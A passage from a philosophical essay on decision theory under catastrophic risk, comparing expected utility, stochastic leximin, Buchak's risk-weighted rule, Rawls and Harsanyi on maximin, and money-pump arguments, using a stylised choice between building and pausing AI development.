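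In the same way, a rescuer can satisfy the axioms and still save one life for certain rather than take a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000, if the rescuer values saving 1,000 people less than 100 times as much as saving one. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization* (2024), acknowledge in a note that claiming ten lives matter ten times as much as one goes beyond the formal theory. The theorem supports maximising expected value only when the values are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so anyone who wants to maximise the expected number of lives, or of happy years, needs a separate argument that these are the right units for measuring risks.

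A person can be very cautious about extinction and still maximise expected utility. Someone who assigns a utility of 0 to extinction, 0.999999 to a modest future and 1 to a great one will risk extinction to turn a modest future into a great one only if the chance of extinction is below one in a million.

A single choice is also very weak evidence of whether somebody satisfies the axioms. If a government builds AI, a utility of 0.6 for the modest future would explain the decision, and if it pauses, a utility of 0.9 would explain that. Carlsmith considers a more extreme version of this worry, in which even a rock maximises expected utility because we can imagine that it assigns a high utility to sitting still. He replies that the axioms apply to the preferences a chooser really has, including preferences about options that never come up, and that these can easily be inconsistent. That seems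 right, but it means that we can use the theorem to criticise a one-off choice only by comparing it with choices the person will never make. A sceptic may wonder why those comparisons matter, and a defender can answer that the axioms are plausible in their own right, or that violating them leads to avoidable losses, as the money-pump arguments are supposed to show.

### Which axiom stochastic leximin breaks

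Stochastic leximin satisfies three of the four axioms. It is complete because, when the only outcomes are extinction, a modest future and a great future, any two different prospects must differ in their probability of extinction or of a modest future. It is transitive because, like alphabetical order, it compares one feature first and uses the next only to break ties.

Independence holds because mixing in a third prospect changes both probabilities of extinction in the same way. Write e(X) for the probability of extinction under X. After the mixture, the difference between X and Y is

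[p · e(X) + (1 − p) · e(Z)] − [p · e(Y) + (1 − p) · e(Z)] = p · [e(X) − e(Y)],

which has the same sign as before. For example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an unstoppable asteroid destroys humanity whatever anyone decides. The total risk of extinction becomes 65 percent with building and 52.5 percent with pausing. The gap has halved, but pausing still carries less risk. If the probabilities of extinction are equal, the same calculation works for the probabilities of a modest future.

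In Allais's example, stochastic leximin selects A and C, because B and D each have a chance of £0 that is one percentage point higher than the alternative. It therefore satisfies Independence in this case, while many people's choices violate it. Maximin, by contrast, violates Independence because it ranks a great future above a modest one but ranks them equally if each comes with a 1 percent chance of extinction.

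Stochastic leximin violates Continuity, which requires some probability p below 1 at which the chooser prefers the gamble pG + (1 − p)E to a certain modest future. Any such gamble carries some risk of extinction and the modest future carries none, so under stochastic leximin the modest future ranks higher even if the risk is one in a trillion. Step 2 of the proof then fails, because there is no probability at which the chooser is indifferent. The modest future can't have a utility below 1, because the chooser would then accept the gamble if the risk of extinction were small enough, and it can't have a utility of 1, because it would then be as good as the great future.

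We can reject Continuity and still use expected utilities. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, describes earlier results by the mathematicians Melvin Hausner and James Wendel, who showed that rankings which satisfy the other three axioms still have utilities, though each outcome may need more than one number. Two are enough in our example. Let extinction be (0, 0), a modest future (1, 0) and a great future (1, 1), and let the second number matter only when the first is tied. Building then has an expected utility of (0.70, 0.70) and pausing has (0.95, 0), so pausing ranks higher because its first number is larger. Stochastic leximin is thus an expected-utility rule in which surviving is infinitely more valuable than any improvement to the future.

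Russell thinks the arguments for Independence are much stronger than those for Continuity, and that Continuity may be only a convenient simplification. He also considers a stronger form of Independence that covers gambles with infinitely many possible results. Anyone whose utilities grow without limit, such as someone who values every additional life equally however many there are, violates this stronger axiom because of gambles like the St Petersburg game. The lexical ranking of our three outcomes satisfies it. A defender of leximin can therefore say that the rule violates only the least secure of the four axioms.

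A better reason to keep Continuity is that every real option carries some risk of extinction, and almost no two options carry exactly the same risk. Someone who follows stochastic leximin would therefore hardly ever base a decision on the difference between a modest future and a great one.

### Three arguments about a single rescue

Carlsmith argues that maximising expected value makes sense even for someone who has "only one shot". He returns to the choice between saving one life for certain and a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000, and supposes it is the only choice the person will ever make. In the second part of his series, he gives three arguments for taking the gamble, none of which relies on the choice being repeated.

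One argument treats a gamble as a series of coin tosses. Suppose somebody is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and an even chance of saving twice as many. Applying this seven times makes saving one person for certain as good as a 1 in 128 chance of saving 128. A 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000 is a better chance of saving more people, so it must be better than saving one for certain.

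This works for people who accept every toss, but some people would accept only fairly generous ones. In Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's version, the rescuer gives up one certain life for an even chance of saving five, then gives up five for an even chance of 15, and then faces an even chance of 30. Someone can accept an even chance of five lives in place of one and refuse an even chance of 30 in place of 15, so a willingness to take modest bets like the one on five lives does not lead to the original gamble, as they suggest it does. To get from one life to 1,000 in seven equal steps, the rescuer must accept an even chance of about 2.7 times as many lives each time. Someone who always demands three times as many can satisfy all four axioms and still save the one. Someone who follows stochastic leximin refuses the first toss because it might save nobody.

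The argument is also less comforting when the stake is civilization. Anyone who would always accept an even chance of extinction for a future twice as good would accept seven such gambles in a row, which together carry a 99.2 percent chance of extinction. Carlsmith recognises that without a limit on utility his reasoning leads to *fanaticism*, and he calls this a red flag. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of something good enough to any certain benefit.

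In another argument, a gamble saves all 1,000 people if ball 1 is drawn from an urn of 100 numbered balls. Bob is one of those people. Every ball is equally likely, so it shouldn't matter if ball 2 saves him instead. If we reassign the others in the same way until each ball saves ten people, the gamble is guaranteed to save ten, which is clearly better than saving one.

But a risk-averse rescuer will think each of these moves is an improvement. Moving Bob to ball 2 leaves his own chances unchanged, but it reduces the chance of saving nobody from 99 percent to 98 percent. The rescuer can then prefer the guarantee of saving ten both to the gamble and to saving one, without preferring the gamble to saving one.

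The moves matter even more clearly when the risk is extinction. Spreading a 1 percent chance of human extinction evenly over 100 balls would turn it into the certain death of about 80 million people. Each person's chance of dying would stay the same, but humanity would survive. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the individual deaths combined, because it also prevents all future generations, must reject the claim that only each person's own chances count.

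Carlsmith's remaining argument is based on what the people in danger would want. If 1,000 people are drowning and the certain option saves one of them at random, each has a 0.1 percent chance of survival. The gamble gives each of them a 1 percent chance, so all 1,000 want the rescuer to gamble. This is a problem for stochastic leximin. A drowning person who applies the rule to their own survival prefers the gamble, because it lowers their chance of death. A rescuer who applies the same rule to the number of people saved chooses the certain option, against their unanimous wishes, and makes each of them ten times less likely to survive.

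If everybody knows in advance whom the certain option will save, that person will object to the gamble. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian accept this but argue that giving one arbitrary person the whole chance of rescue can't be morally better than sharing it equally. That is plausible when all that matters is who survives. But in the build-or-pause example, each person faces three outcomes, not just life or death, so people who agree about the probabilities can still disagree about whether a great future is worth the additional risk. The future generations whose existence is at stake also can't tell us which gamble they would prefer.

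## If expected value is not compulsory, does leximin follow?

Someone might reject both defences of expected value because they think that the long-run arguments fail when a single loss would end the series, and that at least one of the four axioms is mistaken. This frees them from expected value but gives them no reason yet to adopt leximin. Many rules are more cautious than expected value and less cautious than leximin, and some of them favour pausing in the build-or-pause example.

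### From mild risk aversion to maximin

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility covers much of the ground in between. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, the formula is

u(worse) + r(p) · [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The agent starts from the worse outcome and adds a share of what they would gain from the better one. The function r sets that share and describes the agent's attitude to risk. It never falls as p rises, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is less than p, the agent gives the better outcome less weight than its probability.

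Let r(p) = p². The agent who valued Samuelson's bet at the average of the worse of two plays has this r, since two independent plays both go well with probability p². With this r, building scores 0 + 0.70² × 100 = 49, and pausing scores 0 + 0.95² × 60, or about 54. Expected value favoured building by 70 to 57, so moderate risk aversion is enough to reverse the ranking.

The agent has not given survival lexical priority, though. They would build if a great future were worth 111 instead of 100, or if researchers cut the chance of alignment failure from 30 to 26 percent. Stochastic leximin would still favour pausing in both cases.

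Raising the exponent makes the agent more cautious.

| r(p) | Building | Pausing |
|---|---|---|
| p (expected value) | 70 | 57 |
| p^1.5 | 58.6 | 55.6 |
| p² | 49 | 54.2 |
| p^10 | 2.8 | 35.9 |
| 0 unless p = 1 (maximin) | 0 | 0 |

The verdict changes when the exponent passes about 1.67. The last row shows maximin, the limiting case of Buchak's rule. There, the better outcome has no weight unless it is certain, so every gamble is worth the same as its worst outcome.

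Stochastic leximin is also at this end of the range. For any two different prospects in our example, a high enough exponent ranks them as stochastic leximin does, but no single exponent does so for every pair. If the risks of extinction were 5.01 percent for building and 5 percent for pausing, the agent would pause only if the exponent were at least about 4,850. Someone who finds expected value too reckless can choose a much lower exponent.

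A moderate rule can also explain some intuitions that seem to call for special treatment of catastrophes. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, points out that under expected utility theory, cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 51 percent to 50 percent is worth as much as cutting it from 1 percent to zero. One might doubt that the two cuts are equally valuable. An agent with r(p) = p² values the cut from 1 percent to zero about twice as much as the cut from 51 percent to 50 percent.

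A drawback of Buchak's rule is that it violates Independence. Suppose a great future has a 50 percent chance of arriving whatever anyone decides, and otherwise the choice matters as before. Building now leads to a great future with probability 0.85 and scores 0.85² × 100 = 72.25. Pausing has three possible outcomes, so we start from the worst and add each increase in value, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. The score is 0.975² × 60 + 0.5² × 40, or about 67. The agent who was going to pause now builds, although the added chance is the same for both options.

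Defenders of stochastic leximin can claim an advantage here because it satisfies Independence, but that argument doesn't depend on how often the choice occurs. And someone who wants to be cautious without violating Independence can keep all four axioms and assign a higher utility to a modest future.

### Rawls's conditions for maximin

The best-known case for maximin comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), he imagines people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents, aims, or place in society. Rawls argues that people in this "original position" would secure equal basic liberties first and then allow economic inequalities only where these benefit the worst off. He compares their reasoning to maximin.

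Part of his argument resembles the argument from singularity. The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested that self-interested people would agree to a policy of always maximising utility, because over many political decisions each would probably come out ahead. Rawls replies that this works only if the decisions are more or less independent and similar in size, and if people move between social positions at random and live long enough for their gains and losses to average out. But a country that abolishes its tariffs on imported food may permanently weaken its landowners and strengthen its industrialists. He thinks Edgeworth's argument at best supports maximising utility in less important policy questions.

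But Rawls doesn't infer that maximin should govern the greater ones. He says the rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty", and gives a counterexample. One option yields 0 in the first case and n in the second, while the other yields 1/n in the first and 1 in the second. If n is 2, it may be reasonable to choose the second option. If n is 1,000, maximin gives up a chance of 1,000 to guarantee at least a thousandth, and Rawls thinks that at some point as n grows, this choice becomes irrational.

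He thinks maximin becomes plausible in situations with three features, which work best together:

- The chooser has reason to discount any estimate of the probabilities sharply.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

When people care little about further gains, expected value often gives the same advice as maximin. Suppose a safe option guarantees 60 and a risky one yields either 61 or 0. Expected value favours the safe option unless the chance of getting 0 is below about 1.6 percent. Maximin matters only if the chooser suspects the chance might be that low but can't tell whether it is. The build-or-pause example is different, because a great future is worth much more than a modest one and neither option guarantees any minimum above extinction.

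Rawls also leaves room for rules that aren't lexical. He allows that people in the original position might be so averse to risk that a version of average utilitarianism adjusted for this would come very close to his own principle. He also says that we are reluctant to take great risks for our descendants, but may do so when the probable gains, judged by objective information, are so large that our descendants would think it irresponsible to refuse. Someone who gave the worst case lexical priority could not make that exception.

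Rawls does appeal to the choice being made only once. The original agreement is permanent, and "there is no second chance". But he makes this point in a separate argument about what he calls the strains of commitment, not as one of his conditions for using maximin. He argues that people can't sincerely agree to a principle unless they could keep to it even if it turned out very badly for them. Unlike a gambler, who can plan to recover from a loss, they have to accept the result. A person who might have to give up their freedom for the greater good of others could not promise in good faith to do so.

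Extinction doesn't strain anyone's commitment in this way, because it leaves nobody who has to keep the agreement. The argument applies better to irreversible outcomes that people would survive, such as a permanent tyranny. Even there, Rawls says we would have to set the argument aside if every available option involved similar risks.

### Harsanyi's reply

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that maximin would lead to absurd decisions. In Stefánsson's everyday example, crossing a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill slightly increases your risk of being run over. Under maximin, you should leave the money, even if it were a million dollars. Rawls could answer that he never recommended the rule for such cases, so this part of the reply matters mainly to people who want to use maximin more widely than he did.

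Harsanyi's other reply concerns the original position itself. He had already argued, before Rawls first wrote on the subject, that people in such a position should maximise expected utility. If a society has n members and you are equally likely to be any of them, your expected utility is

(1/n) · u₁ + (1/n) · u₂ + … + (1/n) · uₙ,

which is the average utility of its members. Imagine a society in which nine people have a utility of 100 and one has a utility of 10, and another in which all ten have a utility of 11. Maximin selects the equal society, although nine people would be far worse off there and the tenth would gain only one unit. Harsanyi's approach selects the unequal one, whose average is 91.

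Rawls objects that people behind the veil have no grounds for thinking they are equally likely to be anyone, and that assuming so would treat ignorance as evidence of equal chances. He also doubts that the resulting expected utility means anything, because it adds up utilities based on different people's aims, whereas an ordinary expected utility reflects the aims of one chooser.

Rawls and Harsanyi both discuss a choice that people make only once, with their whole lives at stake. They disagree about what to do without evidence for the probabilities, and about whose preferences supply the utilities. Harsanyi accepts the set-up and still rejects maximin, which he could not consistently do if the finality of the choice were enough to establish it.

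### Ignorance, stakes and singularity

A choice can be unrepeated without having unknown probabilities, and the reverse is also possible.

| | Known probabilities | Unknown probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated choice** | Betting on 1,000 tosses of a fair coin | Drawing from 1,000 different urns, each filled by a stranger |
| **Choice made once** | Peirce's two packs of cards | Building a new kind of AI system |

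If ignorance justifies maximin, the rule should also apply to the urns, even though that choice is repeated. If the justification is instead that the choice is made only once, the rule should apply to Peirce's cards, where it absurdly ranks the two packs equally.

The size of the stakes is also separate from whether a choice is repeated and whether its probabilities are known. A traveller with one evening in a strange town who knows nothing about its two restaurants faces an unrepeated choice without probabilities, but hardly needs to guard against the worst possible dinner. Stakes matter, but expected value already takes them into account. If extinction is much worse than we had assumed, we can lower its value, and a large enough change will make pausing the better choice. If the differences between all the outcomes grow in the same proportion, the stakes are higher but the ranking is the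 same.

The fact that a choice is one-off could still support maximin indirectly. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) uses the term *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight, for situations in which people can identify the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. He says this can happen when an event is novel, unique or nonrepeatable. We could therefore repair the argument from singularity by saying that a unique choice has no track record, so its probabilities are unknown, and that maximin is the right rule when probabilities are unknown.

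This version of the argument depends on our not knowing the probabilities, so better evidence could undermine it even if the choice remained unrepeatable. Stefánsson notes that scientists can calculate the probability of an asteroid's hitting Earth with good confidence. The fact that a civilization-ending impact could happen only once doesn't make its probability unknown.

The repair is also little help to people who want to use leximin to argue for a pause. Stochastic leximin requires them to compare the risks, which they can't do under complete ignorance, and state-by-state leximin favours building when applied to the original table.

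### Choosing without probabilities

Several decision rules are available even under complete ignorance. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four, including maximin. The *principle of insufficient reason* treats every state as equally likely. *Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the amount by which an option falls short of the best one in the same state. *Hurwicz's criterion* takes an average of each option's best and worst outcomes, weighted by the chooser's optimism.

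| Rule | Building | Pausing | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason (average) | 66.7 | 40 | Building |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 60 | 100 | Building |
| Hurwicz, with 20 percent weight on the best outcome | 20 | 12 | Building |

The case for pausing in our example rested on a 30 percent chance of extinction if we build and a 5 percent chance if we pause. Without those probabilities, three of the four rules favour building and maximin is indifferent, so not knowing the probabilities doesn't automatically support caution.

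Often we know the probabilities only roughly. Suppose the chance of alignment failure is somewhere between 10 and 50 percent, and the chance of the other catastrophe is fixed at 5 percent. Building then has an expected value between 50 and 90, while pausing has one of 57. Stefánsson describes a rule called *maxmin expected utility*, which compares the lowest expected value each option could have and here favours pausing by 57 to 50. He suggests that this rule may be too cautious, and that one could also give some weight to the highest expected value. Giving it more than 17.5 percent of the weight would favour building. Neither rule gives the worst outcome lexical priority.

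Stefánsson thinks we arguably lack even comparative probabilities for the existential risk from AI. Experts will offer numbers, but would readily admit to guessing. He says we might then consider maximin, postponing the decision until we know more, or choosing a flexible option that lets us respond to new evidence. A pause could both postpone the decision and let us respond to new evidence, provided humanity survives it.

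### Sunstein on uncertainty and AI

Sunstein is sympathetic to maximin under Knightian uncertainty, but doesn't think it always applies. He discusses an example by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who used Rawls's conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each outcome is, B is the obvious choice. But Sunstein worries that such cases are trivial, because avoiding disaster means giving up so little. Real precautions often mean giving up much more, and he says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

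A standard objection to maximin is that it requires infinite risk aversion. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, imagines a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of seriously harming millions. Maximin rules out the drug. Sunstein answers that this kind of objection is misdirected because maximin is meant to apply only when there are no probabilities, in which case we can't say that anyone is giving a tiny risk too much weight.

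That seems a fair defence of maximin under complete ignorance, but it doesn't help stochastic leximin. If serious harm to millions is the worst possible outcome, stochastic leximin also rejects the drug, even though the chance of that harm is known to be only 0.001 percent.

Phillips-Robins denies that policymakers are ever in a state of complete ignorance. A pedestrian at a crossing must either cross or wait, and a government must adopt some policy, even if that policy is to do nothing. He thinks these choices reveal implicit probabilities, which policymakers should try to improve. Sunstein accepts that we can infer probabilities from behaviour, but says the same is true of his two Labradors when they react to mysterious noises. It doesn't follow that the dogs' probabilities are well founded, or that anyone should act on them.

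The inference is also less secure than it looks, because we can't infer probabilities from a choice without assuming a decision rule, and which rule to use is in dispute. If a government with the values in our table builds AI and maximises expected value, it must think the chance of alignment failure is below 43 percent. If it instead follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², it must think the chance is below about 26 percent. Still, Phillips-Robins is right that a government can't avoid choosing, and rough estimates may be better than none.

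Sunstein thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare but does occur. For example, he doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. He advises comparing how bad the worst cases are and how much we would lose by avoiding them, which we can often do roughly without probabilities. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first. Sunstein thinks this makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if that difference hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10.

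He adds that a society facing many catastrophic hazards of unknown probability could ruin itself by following maximin. It might spend everything on eliminating one hazard and have nothing left to prevent other very bad outcomes that had a 90 percent chance of happening. Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. AI is among his examples. If we end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". This conclusion depends on judging when safety is worth what we give up for it, and a lexical rule leaves no room for that judgment.

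### Are precautionary rules inconsistent?

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precautionary rules conflict with other principles of rational choice. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) restates and strengthens two of Peterson's results.

Under one precautionary rule, we should prefer whichever of two options is less likely to cause a catastrophe, and be indifferent if they are equally likely to cause one. Peterson showed that this conflicts with a principle he calls covariance, which says that, other things being equal, a bad outcome is better the less likely it is. Suppose two plans each carry a 5 percent risk of extinction. One has a 65 percent chance of a great future and a 30 percent chance of a modest one, and the other has these chances reversed. The precautionary rule requires indifference, but the first plan is clearly better. Stochastic leximin avoids this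 because it breaks the tie in favour of the first plan.

Peterson's other result uses a weaker precautionary rule. Under this rule, we must avoid the option that is more likely to cause a catastrophe only if neither probability is negligible and the difference between them is large enough. The rule conflicts with an "Archimedean" condition, similar to Continuity, under which a better chance of a good outcome can make up for some additional risk of catastrophe. Stewart shows that the rule also conflicts with the much weaker condition that the chooser may accept a sufficiently greater risk of catastrophe in at least one pair of options.

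The proof is hard to dispute, since one principle permits at least one trade that the other forbids. It shows that nobody can both give catastrophe this kind of priority and accept such a trade. A follower of stochastic leximin already rejects the trade, so the proof doesn't show that precautionary rules are incoherent in themselves. An agent who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² can satisfy the Archimedean condition, because they will accept more risk for a large enough gain.

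Critics have questioned Peterson's assumptions. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that the Archimedean condition treats fatal and nonfatal outcomes as comparable, which a supporter of the precautionary principle may deny. Daniel Steel objected that any exact figure for how much extra risk of catastrophe a given benefit would offset is arbitrary. Stewart's version avoids both objections because it requires only that the riskier option be permissible in at least one case. People don't have to rank every pair of options or find any two exactly equal in value.

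A more direct reply is to accept the conflict and give up the Archimedean condition. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson discusses a proposal by Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches, which Bartha developed further with Steel. The proposal assigns each outcome two utilities, like the two-number version of stochastic leximin, and also gives up only Continuity. The first utility is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The second measures ordinary costs and benefits and only breaks ties. Stefánsson's main objection is about where to draw the line between catastrophes and other outcomes, though he allows that extinction may differ in kind.

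Bartha and DesRoches also defend their rule on practical grounds. Sometimes we have to act even though we can't determine the probabilities and utilities precisely enough to calculate an expected value. If we know that building carries the greater risk of extinction, stochastic leximin can recommend a pause even when we have no idea how large either risk is. This is a real advantage over rules that need more information. But we have to know which option is riskier, and Stefánsson thinks we may not know that for AI. The rule would also be just as useful in a choice we faced every year.

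Stewart considers a different way to combine caution with trade-offs, based on the work of the philosopher Isaac Levi. The chooser first keeps every option that maximizes expected value under at least one reasonable set of probabilities, then uses a second rule to choose among them. If the chance of alignment failure lies between 10 and 50 percent, both building and pausing survive the first step, because building is better below 43 percent and pausing is better above it. Under a cautious second rule, such as maxmin expected utility, the chooser would then pause. This procedure is also lexical, but it puts expected value first. If the evidence narrowed the range to 10 to 20 percent, the first step would eliminate pausing, even though pausing would still carry the lower risk of extinction.

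## Can someone who follows leximin be money-pumped?

According to the argument from incoherence, anyone who violates an axiom of expected utility theory is open to a money pump or a Dutch book. People who follow leximin are harder to exploit than the professor, whose circular preferences made him an easy target. Whether they can be exploited at all depends on how leximin departs from the axioms and on when they have to pay.

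### A professor who plans ahead

The professor lost $60 because he considered each of the dean's offers as it came. Suppose he knows about all three offers in advance, and the dean charges only for the last one. He can then use *backward induction*, which means predicting what he would do at the last offer and using that prediction to decide about the earlier ones. At the last offer, he would hold contract B and pay to get A back. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore leave him with A minus the fee, and he would rather keep C. He prefers C to A, so he accepts C at the first offer, refuses B at the second, and pays nothing.

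Gustafsson presents a pump he developed with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. It works even on people with this kind of foresight, because the dean asks for the money first.

1. The professor holds A. The dean offers to leave him alone for $20.
2. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to exchange A for B at no charge.
3. If he refuses again, the dean offers to exchange A for C at no charge.

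The professor would take C at the third offer. At the second, he is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first, he is choosing between B and A minus $20. He prefers A minus $20, so he pays, although he could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. If adding a penny to every contract wouldn't change his preferences, the dean can extend the series until the fee exceeds $1 million.

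A common complaint about backward induction is that it requires people to trust their judgment in situations they could reach only by making a mistake. This pump avoids the problem because the professor accepts the first offer and has no more choices to make. If he could reach the third offer without a mistake, he would take C there, so refusing B at the second offer would have been a mistake after all. If he could reach the second offer without a mistake, he would take B, so refusing to pay at the first offer would have been a mistake.

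Given what he would do later, the professor is right to pay. Gustafsson criticizes the preferences that put the professor in this position.

### The Independence Money Pump

People whose preferences aren't circular can also be money-pumped if they violate Independence. This pump requires someone who prefers A to B but reverses that preference when the same chance of C is mixed into both. The agent from the last section who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² reverses in this way. They would pause if the choice stood alone, but would build if a great future had a 50 percent chance of arriving whatever anyone decided.

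Suppose that a coin toss will bring the great future on heads, and that developers are due to build if the coin lands tails. An exploiter makes two offers:

1. Before the toss, the agent can make the plan to build binding, for a fee that lowers the value of every outcome by 1.
2. If the agent refuses and the coin lands tails, they can switch from building to pausing at no charge.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Score before the toss |
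|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Great future | Build | 72.25 |
| Pay the fee | Great future, minus 1 | Build, minus 1 | 71.25 |
| Refuse the fee, then switch | Great future | Pause | 67.04 |

If the coin lands tails, the agent will compare 54.15 for pausing with 49 for building, and switch to pausing. They can predict this before the toss, so they know that refusing to pay the fee would lead to pausing on tails, which scores 67.04. Paying scores 71.25, so they pay. But they could have had the same result without the fee by refusing both offers. This is a sure loss, because they end up 1 unit worse off however the coin lands and whatever happens afterwards. The agent would pay any fee up to about 5.2 units to protect themselves from their own later choice.

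Someone who maximises expected value doesn't have this problem. Building has the higher expected value both before the toss (85 against 78.5) and after tails (70 against 57), so they have no reason to bind themselves.

Gustafsson credits this pump to earlier work by Peter Hammond and Katie Steele. Hammond assumed that rational people always carry out a plan they would choose if offered all the available plans at once. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), Steele criticises Hammond's argument but develops a related one, in the style of a Dutch book spread over time. Gustafsson's version relies on a weaker assumption than Hammond's, the *Principle of Unexploitability*, that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free.

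The pump depends on two other important assumptions. The first is that the agent decides after the toss by looking only at what can still happen, which rules out resolute choice. Gustafsson defends this assumption at length. The second is that if you prefer X to Y, there is some payment, perhaps a tiny one, that you could make in every outcome of X and still prefer X to Y. Gustafsson calls this *Unidimensional Continuity of Preference*, and it is a different condition from the Continuity axiom. Leximin violates it, even though it seems harmless.

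### Why the pump fails against maximin

Maximin violates Independence in a different way. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) introduces the axiom with a coin toss between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. Most people would welcome a chance of extra travel money if they got the Freedonia trip. But if Sylvania is the worse trip, the money doesn't improve the worst outcome, so someone who follows maximin is indifferent to it.

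Mixing a third prospect into both options can turn a maximin preference into indifference, but it can't reverse the preference. The worst outcome of a mixture is the worse of the two worst outcomes in it. If A's worst outcome is at least as good as B's, that remains true when we mix the same prospect into both. The Independence Money Pump needs a reversal, so it doesn't work against maximin.

Gustafsson says that ruling out this milder violation takes notably stronger assumptions. In his later book, he does it by turning the indifference into a reversal. Suppose someone prefers a great future worth 100 to a modest one worth 60, but is indifferent between them when each comes with a 1 percent chance of extinction. Suppose there is also a slightly worse version of the great future, worth 90.

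1. The person prefers 90 for certain to 60 for certain.
2. A 99 percent chance of 100 is better than a 99 percent chance of 90, if we assume that improving one possible outcome always improves a prospect.
3. The person ranks a 99 percent chance of 60 equal to a 99 percent chance of 100, and therefore above a 99 percent chance of 90.

This person prefers 90 to 60 but reverses that preference when we add the chance of extinction, so they can be money-pumped. But someone who follows maximin rejects step 2, because when both options carry a 1 percent chance of extinction, they don't care whether the other 99 percent brings 100 or 90.

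The assumption in step 2 is a *dominance principle*, which favours an option that is better in some way and worse in none. Gustafsson notes that even risk-averse people should accept it, and that Buchak accepts a stronger one. He seems right, but then the principle already counts against maximin, because maximin ignores every improvement above the worst outcome. The money pump adds little to that objection.

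### Deleting a shared outcome

State-by-state leximin doesn't have this fault. If two options yield the same outcome in some state, deleting that state doesn't change how the rule ranks them.

To prove this, let N_X(v) be the number of states in which option X yields value v. Let w be the lowest value at which N_X and N_Y differ, and suppose X has fewer states there. If we list each option's outcomes from worst to best, the lists match until X runs out of outcomes with value w. In the next place, Y still has an outcome with value w and X has something better, so leximin ranks X above Y.

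Now suppose that both options yield c in some state, and delete it. N_X(c) and N_Y(c) both fall by one, and the other counts stay the same. For every value v, then, the difference

N_X(v) − N_Y(v)

is the same as before. The counts first differ at the same value, and the same option has fewer states there, so the ranking doesn't change. By the same reasoning, adding a shared outcome doesn't change it either.

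The dominance principle follows. Suppose X is at least as good as Y in every state and better in some. Once we delete the states in which they are equal, X is better in all the remaining states, so in the state where X does worst, Y does worse than X. X therefore has the better worst outcome and ranks higher.

Savage's version of expected utility theory includes a similar condition, P2, under which an outcome that two acts share in some event does not affect how they rank. Baccelli and Hartmann show in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that P2 is equivalent to a kind of dominance condition, so perhaps it is unsurprising that maximin violates both.

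The result also protects the agent from the Independence Money Pump. Suppose they learn that an event has occurred and compare two options. Before learning this, they would have compared two plans with the same outcomes in every state where the event doesn't occur. Removing those states doesn't change the ranking, so the agent has no reason to pay to protect themselves from a later choice.

### Two versions that can reverse

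The proof assumes a fixed list of states. We saw earlier that splitting a state can change what leximin recommends, and that a defender might respond by merging two states whenever each option yields the same outcome in both. But merging states this way creates a cycle of preferences.

| | Foreseen failure of alignment | Unforeseen failure | Other catastrophe if humanity waits | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
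| Build | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Pause | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Slightly worse pause | 59 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Building beats the ordinary pause because we merge the two duplicate failure states. The slightly worse pause beats building because the failure states then differ and stay separate. But the ordinary pause beats the slightly worse one because it is better in one state and equal in the others. These preferences form a cycle, like the professor's.

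Another version of leximin ignores states and compares options only by their sets of possible outcomes. This is a natural way to apply the rule when we can say what might happen but not how. It compares the worst outcomes, then the second worst, and so on, counting each outcome once however many ways it could come about.

This version can reverse its ranking of two sets when we add the same possible outcome to both. It ranks {1, 4} above {1, 2, 9}, because the worst outcomes tie at 1 and the second-worst outcome is higher in the first set, at 4 rather than 2. Adding a 2 to both sets turns {1, 4} into {1, 2, 4} but leaves {1, 2, 9} unchanged, since it already contains a 2. The two worst outcomes now tie, so {1, 2, 9} ranks higher because 9 beats 4.

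The Independence Money Pump seems to work here. Let A have the possible outcomes {1, 4}, let B have {1, 2, 9}, and let C give 2 for certain. The agent starts with a mixture of B and C, whose possible outcomes are {1, 2, 9}. An exploiter offers to make the mixture binding for a fee of 0.1. If the agent refuses and chance selects B, the exploiter will offer to replace B with A.

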